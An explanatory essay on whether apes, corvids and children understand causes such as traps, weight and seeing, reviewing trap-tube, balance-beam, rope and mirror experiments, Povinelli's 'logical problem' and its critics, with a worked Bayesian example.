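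Girndt, Meier and Call, in *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, tested 37 apes, including seven orangutans, on the table with a hole. With two rakes already in position, the chimpanzees chose at chance in their first ten trials, as most of Povinelli's had. But when the apes had a single tool and could choose where to put it, about 80 per cent raked from the correct side on their first trial. They had had no chance to learn a rule during the test, but they might already have had one, such as "keep food away from gaps", which would be useful to any animal that eats in trees.

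In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed*, Seed, Call and colleagues gave eight chimpanzees a transparent box with slots that let them move the food with their fingers instead of a tool. All eight learned to avoid the trap in 40 to 100 trials. This is strong evidence that handling the stick had hidden an ability in the earlier experiments, but much weaker evidence that the chimpanzees understood traps, since they could have learned what the side with the trap looked like in 40 trials.

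To test for such a rule, the team adapted a method they had used with rooks, birds of the crow family that do not usually use tools in the wild. Their tube for rooks had two traps. One had a black disc across the bottom that held the food. The other was harmless, either because a disc across the top let the food slide over it or because it had no disc and the food fell through to the bird. Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the trap that held food. They also succeeded immediately when the experimenters swapped one kind of harmless trap for the other, but they could have done both by avoiding the trap with a disc at the bottom.

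So the experimenters put the two harmless traps in the same tube and blocked one way of getting the food. In one version, they plugged the ends, so the rook could get the food only by letting it fall through the open hole. In the other, they lowered the tube onto a shelf, which put food that fell through the hole out of reach, so the rook had to slide it over the disc and out of the end. No fixed reaction to the disc could succeed in both versions, because the bird had to move the food away from the disc in one and towards it in the other. Six of the seven rooks performed at chance on both versions, but one solved both.

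Only one of the eight chimpanzees passed the equivalent tests. The successful rook and chimpanzee may have quickly learned two separate rules, such as "use the hole when the ends are plugged" and "avoid the hole when the tube is on the shelf". A more general rule would be "move the food along whichever path is clear", and an animal that followed it in new situations would already know something about barriers.

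The chimpanzees that had used the box also rapidly solved a new puzzle with a different size, shape, colour and material, whereas all but one of the inexperienced chimpanzees failed to solve it within 150 trials. Something they had learned from the box must have carried over. It might have been knowledge about barriers, or just the habit of looking at what lies between the food and the exit.

### Crows, children and parrots

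New Caledonian crows use stick tools in the wild, so they seem good candidates for understanding the trap tube. In *Do New Caledonian crows solve physical problems through causal reasoning?*, Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2008) gave six crows a tube with two traps, and three solved it. Those three kept avoiding the trap after the experimenters removed irrelevant features that had accompanied it. They also solved the trap table, which looks quite different from the tube.

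However, the crows failed a version with two holes, where only one hole had a base and could trap the meat. The rule "keep the meat away from holes" explains both results, because it works for the tube and the table but is useless when both options are holes. As Taylor (2020) recounts, the researchers concluded that the crows knew how the meat related to the hole but had not inferred gravity as the cause. Even so, the crows' rule was about something that mattered, and they could apply it to an unfamiliar object.

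Great apes showed almost the reverse pattern. Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares (2008), in *Tubes, tables and traps*, found that apes could solve both a tube and a table designed to pose the same problem, but found no evidence that learning one helped with the other. These results don't justify ranking crows above apes, because the apparatus and the animals' training differed. The review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that parrots have failed most attempts at the trap tube, but warns that simple habits, such as always choosing the same side, can hide what a bird understands.

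Young children also struggle with these puzzles. Horner and Whiten (2007) found that five- and six-year-olds could master the trap tube, but three- and four-year-olds found it difficult and tended to copy a demonstrator's actions even when they didn't matter. Two of the six chimpanzees in the same study learned to avoid the trap, but showed no sign of understanding why it was a trap. On a version of the box that needs no tool, though, all eight of the children aged three and a half succeeded, as did four of eight aged two and a half. A child who fails with the tube may therefore still know quite a lot about holes, and so may a chimpanzee.

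Only one rook and one chimpanzee passed the hardest transfer tests, so an average would hide the most interesting results. Seed, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Chimpanzee 'folk physics'*, see such differences between individuals as useful for explaining how cognition develops and evolves. These differences are also a reason not to generalize from one animal's success to its whole species. If one chimpanzee understands barriers, then chimpanzees can, but most of them may still rely on something simpler.

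### Keeping the cue and removing the cause

Most transfer tests change how a puzzle looks and keep the physical problem the same. Seed's team also tried the opposite. They gave six chimpanzees and six bonobos two strings, each with food at the far end, and cut a five-centimetre gap in the middle of one. Five of the chimpanzees and three of the bonobos learned to pull the unbroken string.

In another version, a lid hid the middle of both strings, and the experimenters stuck a broken string and an unbroken one on top of the lid, directly above the real ones. The gap on the lid was just as reliable a guide to the food. If the apes had been learning to associate a visible gap with getting no food, they should have managed this version too, but none of them did in 100 trials.

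Seed and colleagues take this as evidence that the apes used knowledge of how connected things behave. The result does count against the idea that the apes would use any visible gap as a cue. But the strings on the table moved when an ape pulled them, and the intact one brought the food along, while the strings on the lid never moved. An ape could have learned to look for a gap in whatever moved when it pulled, without having a general idea of connection.

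Children struggled with the lid as well. None of those aged two and a half or three and a half solved the covered version when they were given it first, and only half of those aged six and a half did. Using one string as a sign for another may be harder than seeing that a broken string won't pull anything. Children who could not use the sign still knew about broken strings, so the apes' failure with the lid is not evidence that they lack this knowledge either.

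Gema Martin-Ordas and Josep Call made a similar comparison with falling food. They hid food under one of two cups on a platform and slid each cup sideways over a square hole. One hole was open and the other had a clear plastic cover, and the cup with the food always crossed the covered hole. Apes picked that cup more often than chance, starting with the first trial. In another condition, both holes were covered while the cups moved, and the experimenter uncovered one afterwards. The platform looked the same as before when the apes chose, but they no longer picked the cup with the food more often than chance.

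The apes were therefore responding to what had happened to the cups, which rules out the rule "choose the cup that is not beside a hole". They could still have been following the rule "food is lost when it is moved across a gap". As with the crows, this rule concerns the right feature, but the experiment does not show whether the apes' use of it was based on any understanding of support.

Apes were less successful when an object dropped through a tube. *Intuitions about gravity and solidity in great apes* (2010) reports that they did not understand how the tube guides the object to its hiding place. They sometimes used information about the tube, but not reliably, and mostly searched using other clues. Any knowledge they had of holes did not include a general understanding of how solid objects fall.

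Povinelli's contrast between first-order and higher-order representation leaves little room for such partial knowledge. Either an animal represents what it can perceive, or it represents unobservable causes. Seed and colleagues propose three kinds of knowledge instead, and illustrate them with the trap:

| Kind of knowledge | How the animal takes the trap | What should happen on new tests |
|---|---|---|
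| Perceptual | As a horizontal line to stay away from | It avoids similar-looking lines, even where they could not trap food |
| Structural | As a solid barrier | It copes with a new colour or texture, and could find the barrier by touch in the dark |
| Symbolic | A coloured sticker can stand for a barrier | It can use a sign that has no physical effect on the food |

On this view, the successful apes and crows have structural knowledge. Seed and colleagues call its contents "proto-concepts" and reserve "concepts" for the symbolic kind. So even some of Povinelli's main critics credit these animals with less than a full concept, though their reason is that the animals don't use arbitrary signs. By Colin Allen's standard, which doesn't require signs, an ape that corrected its own mistakes about barriers could have a concept of a barrier.

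Trying the puzzle in the dark would help separate a rule about a visible line from knowledge of a solid object. An ape that had learned to solve the puzzle by sight and then solved it by touch could hardly be avoiding a line it couldn't see. It might have learned separately how barriers feel, but it would still have to connect that feeling with the trap it had seen.

### Choosing a hammer by its weight

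Unlike a trap, which is a problem because food falls into it, a hammer works because it is heavy. Padana's two logs weighed about the same, so the experiment could not show whether weight mattered to her.

In 2009, Visalberghi's team offered wild capuchins stones whose size and colour either gave no clue to their weight or gave a misleading one. The monkeys still chose suitable hammers, as Seed and colleagues report. When they could not judge a stone by looking at it, they touched and handled the stones first. This rules out "take the biggest stone" and most other rules about appearance. The monkeys could still have been following the rule "take the stone that is hardest to lift", which is a good way to choose a hammer and requires no thought about what will happen to the nut.

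Chimpanzees can also choose a hammer by its weight. Claudia Schrauf and colleagues reported in 2012 that chimpanzees did this when given three hammers that differed only in weight. Their experience with the hammers affected their choices. A chimpanzee might have worked out that a heavier hammer strikes harder, or it might have picked the one that felt like the hammer that worked last time.

In *World without Weight* (2012), Povinelli argues that chimpanzees respond to weight without conceiving of it. A person can feel a stone pull at her arm, watch a branch bend under a fruit and see one side of a balance sink, and recognise all three as effects of a single property, which she never perceives apart from its effects. According to Povinelli, a chimpanzee perceives the pull, the bend and the sinking, and has rules about what tends to follow each, but lacks the idea that a single property causes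 all three.

A climbing chimpanzee has to choose branches that will hold it, and it could do this with such rules. For example, it could avoid branches below a certain thickness without ever considering its own weight. That rule would fail on a thick, rotten branch unless the chimpanzee also had a rule about rot.

Two experiments by Daniel Hanus and Josep Call make this account harder to defend. In one, chimpanzees had to find juice in one of five identical opaque bottles. The full bottle was much heavier than the others, and the chimpanzees soon learned to open it first. In a second condition, all five bottles weighed the same because the other four held water, and the juice bottle was a different colour. The same chimpanzees never learned to use the colour, though it was as reliable as weight had been.

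In another experiment, where weight and colour were both arbitrary signs of a reward, apes learned about weight no faster than about colour, which suggests that they don't simply notice weight more. They seem to treat weight as relevant when it has something to do with what is inside a container. Povinelli could reply that chimpanzees have handled plenty of full and empty things and know that the full ones are harder to lift, a rule that concerns only what a chimpanzee can feel.

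In the other experiment, the chimpanzees couldn't lift anything. Hanus and Call put a cup on each end of a balance beam, hid food in one and released the beam. The side with the food went down, and the chimpanzees chose the lower cup more often than chance. They had no such preference when the beam was fixed at a slant. They also didn't prefer the lower cup when the beam stayed level after its release and the experimenter pushed one side down, although the cups ended in the same places.

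A rule about low cups or about cups that move down would have produced the same choice every time. "Choose the cup that sinks by itself" fits all the results. Chimpanzees could have learned something like it from branches, which sag under fruit without anyone pushing them. But to follow this rule they have to take account of what made the cup move, which can fairly be called a judgement about causes. Anyone who thinks the rule is only about perceptible events has to explain why the chimpanzees disregarded the sinking when they saw the experimenter's hand.

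The bottles test the felt pull and the beam tests the visible sinking, but Povinelli asks whether chimpanzees connect the two. An experimenter could let a chimpanzee lift two closed bags, then put them in the cups and hide the beam behind a screen before releasing it. If the chimpanzee expected the heavier bag to go down, it would have used what it felt to predict something it had not yet seen, which is one use of a concept of weight. A chimpanzee might have learned this connection from carrying fruit and watching branches, so success would not settle the dispute, and Povinelli thinks no such experiment could.

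Povinelli and Henley object that researchers often confuse what a behaviour achieves with how the animal represents the situation. An animal that chooses the heavier stone gets the same result as a person with the concept of weight, but it may not have that concept. In *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* (2020), Povinelli adds that higher-order thoughts depend on first-order ones. A chimpanzee that had the concept of weight would still have to start from the pull on its arm, so finding that it uses the pull is no evidence that it lacks the concept.

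### Whether a tool is *for* anything

An animal can know that a good hammer is heavy without knowing that a hammer is for striking. Children seem to look for a tool's function from a very early age. In 2005 Krista Casler and Deborah Kelemen reported that after seeing an adult use a new tool once, two-year-olds treated it as made for that purpose and avoided using it for another task it suited equally well.

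In one way, the children's behaviour looks less intelligent than an ape's, because they passed over a tool that would have worked. But the experiment is informative because the tool's physical properties did not show which job it was for. Copying how the adult used the tool would explain the children's choice, while picking whatever had the right shape would not, so they may have been following a custom rather than thinking about functions. For an artefact such as a hammer, though, following the custom is a large part of knowing what it is for.

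Researchers also test apes for functional fixedness, a reluctance to use a familiar object in a new way. In one experiment, chimpanzees that had long drunk from a water dispenser, and had probably spat the water at visitors, failed to use water from it to reach a piece of food. *Great Apes Do Not Learn Novel Tool Use Easily* (Gruber, 2016) reports the proposal that they saw the dispenser as something for drinking. But an animal with a strong habit of drinking from the dispenser would behave the same way even if it had no idea of the dispenser's purpose. A child who rejects a suitable tool while holding an alternative gives better evidence of such an idea than an ape that cannot think of a solution.

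Thibaud Gruber has tested apes with honey in a hole too deep for their fingers. Wild chimpanzees of the Sonso community in Uganda never use sticks to get food, though they chew leaves into sponges to soak up water. None of the 40 chimpanzees that tried his experiment made a stick tool, but by 2013 ten of them had used leaf-sponges on the honey.

Those ten at least did not treat a leaf-sponge as being only for water. They used a familiar tool on a new substance, though soaking up honey is much like soaking up water. The other 30 kept using their fingers. They spent a median of about two minutes at the hole, compared with about six for the sponge users, so some of them may have lost interest before finding a better method.

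Gruber also left a stick standing in the honey. Twenty chimpanzees pulled it out, and some licked it clean, but none put it back, even though the stick had just brought up honey in front of them. Gruber suggests they did not understand that the stick could be a tool. Fixedness doesn't explain this well, because the Sonso chimpanzees use sticks for nests and play and have no feeding use for them that could interfere. They may have seen the honey-covered stick as something to lick.

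Chimpanzees at Kanyawara, 180 kilometres away, do use sticks to get honey in the wild, and they also did so in Gruber's experiment. They started making a tool after about 20 seconds on average. But the two communities live in different forests and may differ in other ways. A comparison of orangutans in a single rescue centre in Sumatra avoids part of this problem.

Wild orangutans west of Sumatra's Alas River use sticks to fish for honey, but nobody has seen orangutans east of the river do so. At the centre, young orphans from both sides each watched a keeper pour honey into a hole in a log, then had a branch and ten minutes to get the honey out. Nine of 13 western orangutans succeeded, compared with two of ten eastern ones, according to Scientific American's *Is Orangutan Culture Made of Ideas?*.

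Afterwards the orangutans had to choose a straight or a curved stick to rake in food that was out of reach. Ten of the 13 western orangutans and four of the ten eastern ones succeeded. The difference was not statistically significant, and Gruber's team concluded that the two groups differed in what they knew about honey rather than in their general ability to use sticks.

That conclusion relies heavily on a small sample. The western orangutans' success rate was higher by 49 percentage points with the honey and by 37 with the rake. With 23 animals, a gap of 37 points can easily fail to reach significance even if one group really is better with sticks. The team's statistical model is better evidence. In it, an orangutan's origin predicted its success with honey, but its age, sex and success at raking did not. However, the model used the same 23 animals, so it could also have missed a moderate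 effect.

Most of the orangutans that succeeded with honey had come to the centre very young. Orangutans usually do not use tools until about four or become skilled until six or seven, and only two of the successful ones might have reached that age in the wild. Gruber's team therefore speculated that they had arrived with an idea, something like "stick to get honey", picked up by watching their elders. They would have had the knowledge before the skill, the reverse of a patient who keeps the skill after losing the concept. The ages for tool use come from a single field study, and an infant may have practised more than observers noticed. Watching adults might also have given the orphans only a general interest in poking sticks into holes.

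Even if the idea was "stick to get honey", it need not include the thought that the stick is *for* honey. Most of the western orangutans also used sticks as rakes. Unlike the two-year-olds, they showed no sign of reserving sticks for one purpose, but they had no reason to, because the raking sticks were different objects from the honey branch and there was no equally good alternative to a stick.

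A fairer comparison would start with two different tools, either of which could fish for honey or rake in food. An orangutan would watch another orangutan fish for honey with one tool, and would later be given both tools when it needed to rake in food. If it raked with the other tool, it would be behaving like the children. The experimenter would need to wash the honey tool before the raking test, because otherwise the orangutan might put it aside to lick.

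## Whether any behavioural test could settle the question

Even if an orangutan left the honey tool alone and raked in food with the other one, Povinelli would say that we still did not know whether it thought of the first tool as *for* honey. He would not need to fault any detail of the experiment, because he thinks all experiments of this kind share a flaw: they rely on inferring how an animal thinks from what it does.

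### Candy's coconut

Povinelli begins with Candy, one of the seven chimpanzees he studied for about twenty years. Candy crushed a mango with a coconut, then cracked the coconut open. He credits her with a good deal of knowledge. She does not forget what a coconut can do to a mango when a nearby squabble distracts her, and once she has learned to open pecans, a walnut does not baffle her. But he doubts that anyone could show from her behaviour that she thinks about force or weight.

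To use the coconut, Candy needs first-order representations of how coconuts, mangoes and blows look, feel and sound. A higher-order concept of force would depend on these representations, because without them she could not tell that a swinging coconut is a case of force. But she could have the representations without the concept. Povinelli calls this the Asymmetric Dependency Problem.

When Candy swings the coconut, she presumably expects the mango to split. She might simply have learned that a split mango follows the swing, or she might connect the two through the idea of force. Either way, she starts from the same perceptions and does the same thing. Povinelli argues that her success gives us no reason to suppose she also uses the idea of force, since the learned link is enough to explain what she does.

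He first worked out this argument with Jennifer Vonk in 2003 and 2004, while discussing whether chimpanzees understand that others can see. He now applies it to gravity, weight, time and every other higher-order concept. He claims that these experiments cannot provide "unique evidence" for such concepts, not that the concepts have no effect on behaviour.

Povinelli also argues that experimenters face a dilemma. They began testing tool use in the laboratory because they thought an animal could crack nuts in the wild using first-order representations alone. If an animal could also pass their experiments that way, the experiments have not settled the question. If the experiments count as evidence anyway, then so does wild nut-cracking, and the experiments were unnecessary.

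Candy may still have concepts. Povinelli writes of her "abstracted set of concepts", and a first-order representation that covers pecans and walnuts might well satisfy Colin Allen's standard if she could also notice and correct her mistakes. Povinelli's argument is compatible with Candy or Padana having a concept such as "thing that cracks hard things", but it casts doubt on the claim that either has the concept "hammer", because nobody can tell what a tool is for just by looking at it.

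### Seven steps and a crow

Povinelli offers a seven-step method for checking whether his argument applies to an experiment. The table applies these steps to one of the cases he discusses, a 2009 experiment by Auguste von Bayern's team with four New Caledonian crows. The birds learned to push down a platform with their beaks to get a worm. When they could no longer reach the platform, two of them dropped stones onto it through a tube.

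| Step | Applied to the crows |
|---|---|
| 1. List what the animal has to perceive, in neutral words | A platform, a worm, a tube and stones. When a beak touches the platform, it drops |
| 2. Bring out the researchers' unstated assumptions | The crow drops the stone in order to make the platform fall |
| 3. Describe the measured behaviour in neutral words | The crow drops a stone into the tube |
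| 4. Describe the comparison conditions in the same way | The platform is within reach of the beak |
| 5. List relevant experience, and what the species is ready to learn | New Caledonian crows already use sticks to touch things they cannot reach |
| 6. Write out the best argument for the concept | The crow learns that contact makes the platform fall, understands this as an effect of force, and infers that a stone will have the same effect |
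| 7. Delete the concept and see whether the rest is enough | The crow learns that contact makes the platform fall, and uses a stone to make contact |

Povinelli concludes that contact is enough to explain the behaviour, without any appeal to force. He adds that the crows may have been trying to touch the worm with whatever they had, rather than to make the platform fall. When the experimenters later let the same birds choose between sticks and stones, the birds always chose sticks.

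The method is a good way to find where a researcher has assumed a concept without arguing for it, but its seventh and last step is less conclusive than it looks. The crows had learned about the platform with their beaks, so to use stones they had to treat a falling stone as another case of contact. Povinelli allows this because he thinks perceptual categories can be quite general, but he doesn't say how general a category can become before it counts as higher-order. Without that limit, the seventh step will give the same result for any experiment.

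A further experiment could at least test whether contact is all that matters to the crow. If it is, the crow should be as willing to use a hollow stone as a solid one. A crow that preferred the solid stone would be treating weight as relevant to making the platform fall. Povinelli could then say that what matters is contact by something hard to lift, but that would be a different explanation from his original one.

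Taylor, whose team ran the two-trap experiments with crows, reviews what he calls growing evidence that New Caledonian crows cannot reason about unobservable causes. He does not defend the idea that they understand force.

### Begging from people who cannot see

Povinelli directs the same criticism at his own best-known experiments. In the 1990s, he and Timothy Eddy let his seven chimpanzees beg from either of two familiar caretakers, only one of whom could see them. When one caretaker faced them and the other faced away, the chimpanzees begged from the one facing them, from the start.

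The chimpanzees might have known that the caretaker facing them could see them, or only that holding out a hand to someone facing them gets them food. So the experimenters had both caretakers face the chimpanzee, one with a blindfold over her eyes and the other with a blindfold over her mouth. The chimpanzees begged from the caretaker whose eyes were covered just as often as from the other.

They later learned to choose correctly in this and similar conditions, typically within 4 to 20 trials. But Povinelli and Eddy had predicted the pattern of early successes and failures for animals that pay attention to posture and faces without thinking about seeing. Juliane Kaminski's team later confirmed several of the main findings.

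At around the same age, these chimpanzees did other things that seemed to show an understanding of sight. They followed people's gaze, and when someone turned to look at a barrier, where the chimpanzees looked depended on whether it was transparent. When a partner was looking at a dull object instead of the food, they adjusted their begging to compensate. Povinelli writes that his everyday assumptions about minds misled him twice, first leading him to expect too much of the chimpanzees and then leaving him unprepared for how much they could do.

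In 2000 Brian Hare's team reported that low-ranking chimpanzees competing for food with a dominant one took account of whether a barrier was opaque. Many researchers saw this as evidence that chimpanzees know what others can see. They explained the begging results by suggesting that chimpanzees use this knowledge when competing but not when cooperating.

Povinelli objects that chimpanzees beg from one another in the wild, and that his own chimpanzees did well on several cooperative tests. He also says that members of the group that most strongly promoted the explanation have since found evidence against it. Hare's result was also hard to reproduce and turned out to depend on how far apart the bananas were. But Povinelli's main point is that even a result that everyone could reproduce would not show that a chimpanzee has the concept of seeing. Any chimpanzee with that concept must also be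 able to recognise faces, eyes and barriers, and that ability might be enough to produce the result.

### Two ends of a rope

Povinelli and Henley report an attempt to design a better experiment, using the same seven chimpanzees, by then about twenty years old. Food lay out of reach on a sliding block with a peg sticking up from it. On some trials a loop of rope went round the peg, and pulling the loop brought the food closer. On others the rope was untied, with both ends near the chimpanzee. Pulling one end dragged the rope off the peg, so the chimpanzee had to pull both.

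All seven chimpanzees got the food every time with the loop. With the untied rope, only two succeeded on the first trial and one on the second, but most improved quickly. From the sixth trial to the twelfth, five of them made only one mistake in a combined 35 trials. The other two, Megan and Mindy, remained unreliable.

The five may have learned only to grab both lengths and pull, without understanding that the rope must tighten round the peg. That rule would explain what they did with both ropes, since they had also started taking hold of both sides of the loop, where one side was enough. A reviewer of the paper suggested another explanation, that a chimpanzee might have grabbed the second end because it wanted more rope.

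Povinelli and Henley argue that no result, not even perfect scores from the first trial, could have shown that the chimpanzees were thinking about force or connection. Researchers often give special weight to first trials because the animal has had no chance to learn during the test. However, these chimpanzees had spent nearly twenty years handling ropes, sticks, chains and sacks, and they would have had no idea how to approach a task that resembled nothing in their past. The experimenter therefore needs a task familiar enough to make sense to the animal but unfamiliar enough to require a concept, and there is no principled way to decide how familiar that is.

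Measuring how fast an animal learns does not help either, because no theory predicts how fast it could learn without the concept. Even the number of trials can be misleading, because a chimpanzee that watches the far end of a rope slide away may learn several things in a single trial.

The reviewer proposed another task, in which an ape has to float a peanut out of a narrow tube by spitting water into it. Orangutans have done this, first spitting after an average of nine minutes. Povinelli and Henley reply that the ape may just be trying to touch the peanut with the water, as it would with a stick. The experimenters have fixed the tube in place, made it too narrow for fingers and removed all the sticks, so there is little else to try. At least one chimpanzee urinated into the tube. Once some water has raised the peanut, the ape has a good reason to add more.

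This is a plausible account of the first mouthful. To test it, an experimenter could let an ape discover in a pool that some foods float and others sink, then offer it both kinds in tubes. If it spat only on the food that floats, a wish to touch the food could not explain its choice. Povinelli and Henley could still say that the ape had learned which foods come up in water, but that rule is much closer to the idea of floating than "touch the peanut".

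### A worked example

A test can count against one explanation and leave another untouched. Some invented numbers help to show how this works. Suppose an orangutan has to choose between two hammers on each trial, and the heavier one is always better. The bigger hammer is the heavier one on only half the trials. We consider three explanations of how she chooses:

- She has the concept, and picks what would make a good hammer.
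- She follows rule A, "take the bigger one".
- She follows rule B, "take the one that is harder to lift".

Before the test, we give a probability of 0.2 that the orangutan has the concept, 0.6 that it follows rule A and 0.2 that it follows rule B. If it has the concept or follows rule B, it should choose correctly on 90 per cent of trials, allowing for lapses. If it follows rule A, it should choose correctly on 50 per cent. The orangutan gets nine out of ten right.

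With the concept or rule B, the chance of exactly nine successes is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.387. With rule A it is 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0098. We apply Bayes's theorem by multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding chance, which gives 0.0775 for the concept, 0.0059 for rule A and 0.0775 for rule B. Dividing each by their total, 0.1608, gives new probabilities of about 48, 4 and 48 per cent.

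Rule A started as the most likely explanation and is now very unlikely. But the concept and rule B are as evenly matched as they were at the start, and a thousand more trials of the same kind would not change that.

A transfer test could settle the question. We now offer the orangutan a solid hammer and a soft bag of sand of the same weight and size. If she is using either rule, she has to guess and should choose correctly 50 per cent of the time, whereas the concept would still let her choose correctly 90 per cent of the time. The table shows what we should think if she gets nine out of ten right again, or only five.

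| Explanation | Before any test | After 9 of 10 on the first test | Then 9 of 10 on the transfer test | Or 5 of 10 on the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 20% | 48% | 97% | under 1% |
| Rule A | 60% | 4% | under 1% | 7% |
| Rule B | 20% | 48% | 2% | 92% |

Povinelli would not accept the 97 per cent, because we left out rule C, "take the one that is hard to lift and hard to the touch". Rule C predicts the same choices as the concept on both tests. Suppose we give it a starting probability of 5 per cent, taken from rule B. After scores of nine on both tests, the concept ends up at about 79 per cent and rule C at about 20. The concept was four times as likely as rule C at the start and still is. The tests have almost ruled out the other explanations, but the preference for the concept over rule C comes entirely from the starting probabilities.

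Concepts depend on first-order representations, so an animal with the concept of weight must be able to feel weight. But this doesn't tell us what proportion of the animals that can feel weight also have the concept. Similarly, everyone who can reverse a lorry can also drive one forwards, but it doesn't follow that someone driving a lorry on the motorway probably can't reverse it.

### Whether the problem is special

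In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), the philosopher Marta Halina discusses the view that an animal's success is no evidence that it understands minds if the success can be explained another way. The worked example shows why this view is too strong. Rule B fully explained the first result, yet the probability of the concept rose from 20 to 48 per cent because the result was hard to explain by rule A. Povinelli's claim holds if it means only that the result did not favour the concept over rule B.

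This also answers his dilemma about wild chimpanzees. Watching an animal crack nuts in a forest might not eliminate any of rules A, B and C, while an experiment could eliminate A and B. The experiment would then be worth doing even though it did not eliminate C.

Povinelli's claim about failure is harder to defend. He holds that an animal's successes cannot show that it has a concept, but that consistent failure on transfer tests might show that it lacks one. We could consistently say this about proof, but not about evidence. If failing a test would make it less probable that the animal has the concept, then passing must make it more probable, at least slightly. In the example, a score of five would have cut that probability from 48 per cent to under one per cent, which is possible only because a higher score would have raised it.

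Povinelli could avoid this by giving up the idea that we can learn anything from failures. He does say it is debatable whether failures can support a strong argument. But if he did give up that idea, the blindfold results would not be evidence that his chimpanzees lacked the concept of seeing.

In another 2015 paper, *There is no special problem of mindreading in nonhuman animals*, Halina argues that Povinelli's problem is only a version of a general sceptical puzzle, the theoretician's dilemma. A theory can use something unobservable, such as electrons, to connect some observations to others. In principle, one could list the links between the observations and leave out the electrons. Physicists don't doubt that electrons exist for this reason, and Halina thinks that psychologists likewise don't have to solve the puzzle before offering evidence that animals understand minds.

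The comparison is helpful but not exact. Someone who leaves electrons out of physics usually has no rival account of what is in the wire, whereas Povinelli has a rival account of what is in Candy's head, and it might be true. Scientists often have to choose between explanations that fit the same facts, usually by looking for a case where the predictions differ. This supports Halina's view that the problem is ordinary, but it doesn't mean that anyone has found such a case.

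Halina also thinks that variety helps. If chimpanzees respond correctly to what others can see in many situations that share no visible feature, no single simple rule will explain their success. Povinelli can add a rule for each situation, but only after seeing the result, and an account that could have fitted any result did not predict this one. For example, a theory that treats every score from 0 to 10 as equally likely gives a score of 9 a probability of 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for a theory that predicts success on nine trials in ten.

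Povinelli and Henley deny that their explanations are made up as they go along, since the same argument applies to every experiment, including those nobody has run. This defence holds better for the general argument than for the particular rules, which someone has to supply each time. The concept's supporters often have no exact predictions either. Having a concept does not always lead people to do what an experimenter expects, as the students who avoided a harmless trap showed.

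Researchers show no sign of agreeing. Vonk (2020), who helped devise the original argument, observes that they now seem more willing to credit several species with higher-order thinking than they were around the time of Povinelli's first book on tools, though some remain sceptical. *Towards ending the animal cognition war* (2021) proposes describing animals' causal understanding along three dimensions. That seems a better way to describe an orangutan that follows rule C, which is well beyond "take the bigger one", but may still lack the concept.

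### Goggles and mirrors

In the 1990s, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a test that aims to prevent an animal from relying on a learned rule about behaviour. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles that look different but both appear opaque from the outside. It can see through only one pair. Then it meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs. If it begs from the person who can see, it cannot be relying on how people in those goggles behave, because it has never met any, so it must be using its own experience of wearing them.

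In 2015 Katja Karg and colleagues published two experiments based on this idea. Instead of wearing goggles, chimpanzees learned from experience which of two objects they could see through. Later, a person looked at one of the objects while both looked opaque from where the chimpanzee was. The chimpanzees' experience made no difference to whether they followed the person's gaze. But it did affect their behaviour when the person was competing with them for food, and they acted as if they knew which object the competitor could see through.

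Fumihiro Kano and colleagues combined the idea with a test of false belief in 2019. Apes first experienced a barrier that looked the same from a distance but was either opaque or see-through close up. They then watched a film in which someone moved an object while an actor was behind a similar barrier. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to look where the actor would wrongly expect to find the object.

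These experiments rule out many of the simpler explanations. An ape could not tell from the person's face, posture or surroundings whether the person could see, because these looked the same whichever kind of barrier the ape had tried. However, saying that the competitive test was the better one is not enough to explain Karg's mixed results, because Povinelli's objections to the idea that chimpanzees use such knowledge only when competing apply here too.

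Povinelli names both studies among those his method defeats, and he is less hopeful than he once was about the tests he and Vonk proposed. An ape could pass them without any idea of seeing if it had learned that nothing on the far side of the opaque barrier affected what it did, and expected the same to be true of anyone else behind it. But it would have used a private experience to predict someone else's mistake, which is much of what the concept of seeing enables people to do. If this still counts as a first-order explanation, then the first-order explanation includes most of what the experiment was designed to detect.

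The philosopher Robert Lurz, who named Povinelli's argument "the logical problem", accepts that the difficulty is real but thinks better experiments can overcome it. In 2018 his team had chimpanzees beg from a person on a stool who faced away from them. In one condition, the chimpanzees could see the person's face in a mirror, looking back at them. In another, a photograph of the face replaced the mirror. In a third, the person looked over one shoulder. They begged more with the mirror and the turned head than with the photograph.

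Lurz's team argued that the chimpanzees had no experience of being fed by someone who was looking at them in a mirror, so they must have realised that the person could see them. Povinelli replies that a face in a mirror has depth and looks alive, while a photograph doesn't. Chimpanzees would probably also beg less from a cardboard cut-out of a person than from a real one. This is a good objection to using a photograph as the comparison, but an experimenter could meet it with a more lifelike one, such as the mirrored face of a person with closed eyes.

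Povinelli thinks more controls cannot help, because no experimenter can remove the face. A chimpanzee that could not see a face would have nothing to interpret, even if it understood seeing. He is right about the face, but a control only has to keep the suspected cue and change whether the person can see. Each such control can rule out one explanation, but not every explanation someone might think of later.

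Heyes (2014) writes in *Animal mindreading* that many enthusiasts in the field have become sceptics since 2000, that the methods have become more limited, and that it is no longer clear what the research is trying to find.

### Looking for characteristic mistakes

Different mental processes can produce the same correct answer but often go wrong in different ways. For this reason, Alex Taylor, Colin Allen and two colleagues recommended in 2022 that researchers studying animals and machines use signature tests, like Pfungst's analysis of Hans's mistakes.

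The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* mentions a 2021 experiment in which magic tricks deceived Eurasian jays. Moving a treat very fast from one hand to the other fooled the jays, as it fools people. Tricks in which a magician only pretends to pass something across did not fool them. People fall for those because they have expectations about hands that jays presumably lack. The jays' pattern of mistakes is more informative than a single score because it suggests which part of the human process they share.

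To use this method on the concept of weight or force, we would need to know what mistakes the concept causes. Povinelli and Henley think nobody does. They would like researchers to stop testing animals for higher-order thinking for now and study adult humans instead. For example, researchers could prompt people to think about force while they do a simple task, and see whether this makes them faster, slower or less accurate. If it had a reliable effect on their behaviour, which Povinelli and Henley call a causal fingerprint, researchers could then look for the same effect in animals.

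Despite Povinelli's pessimism, this is a sensible proposal for a behavioural test. It also takes into account that people are poor judges of when they use their own concepts. In a study he describes, adults carried devices that interrupted them 30 times in a day and asked what they were thinking about. They reported thinking about actions more than mental states, and reported thinking about mental states more often when they were not interacting with anyone. If people can get through a conversation without thinking about minds, a chimpanzee's success in a similar exchange is weak evidence that it thinks about minds.

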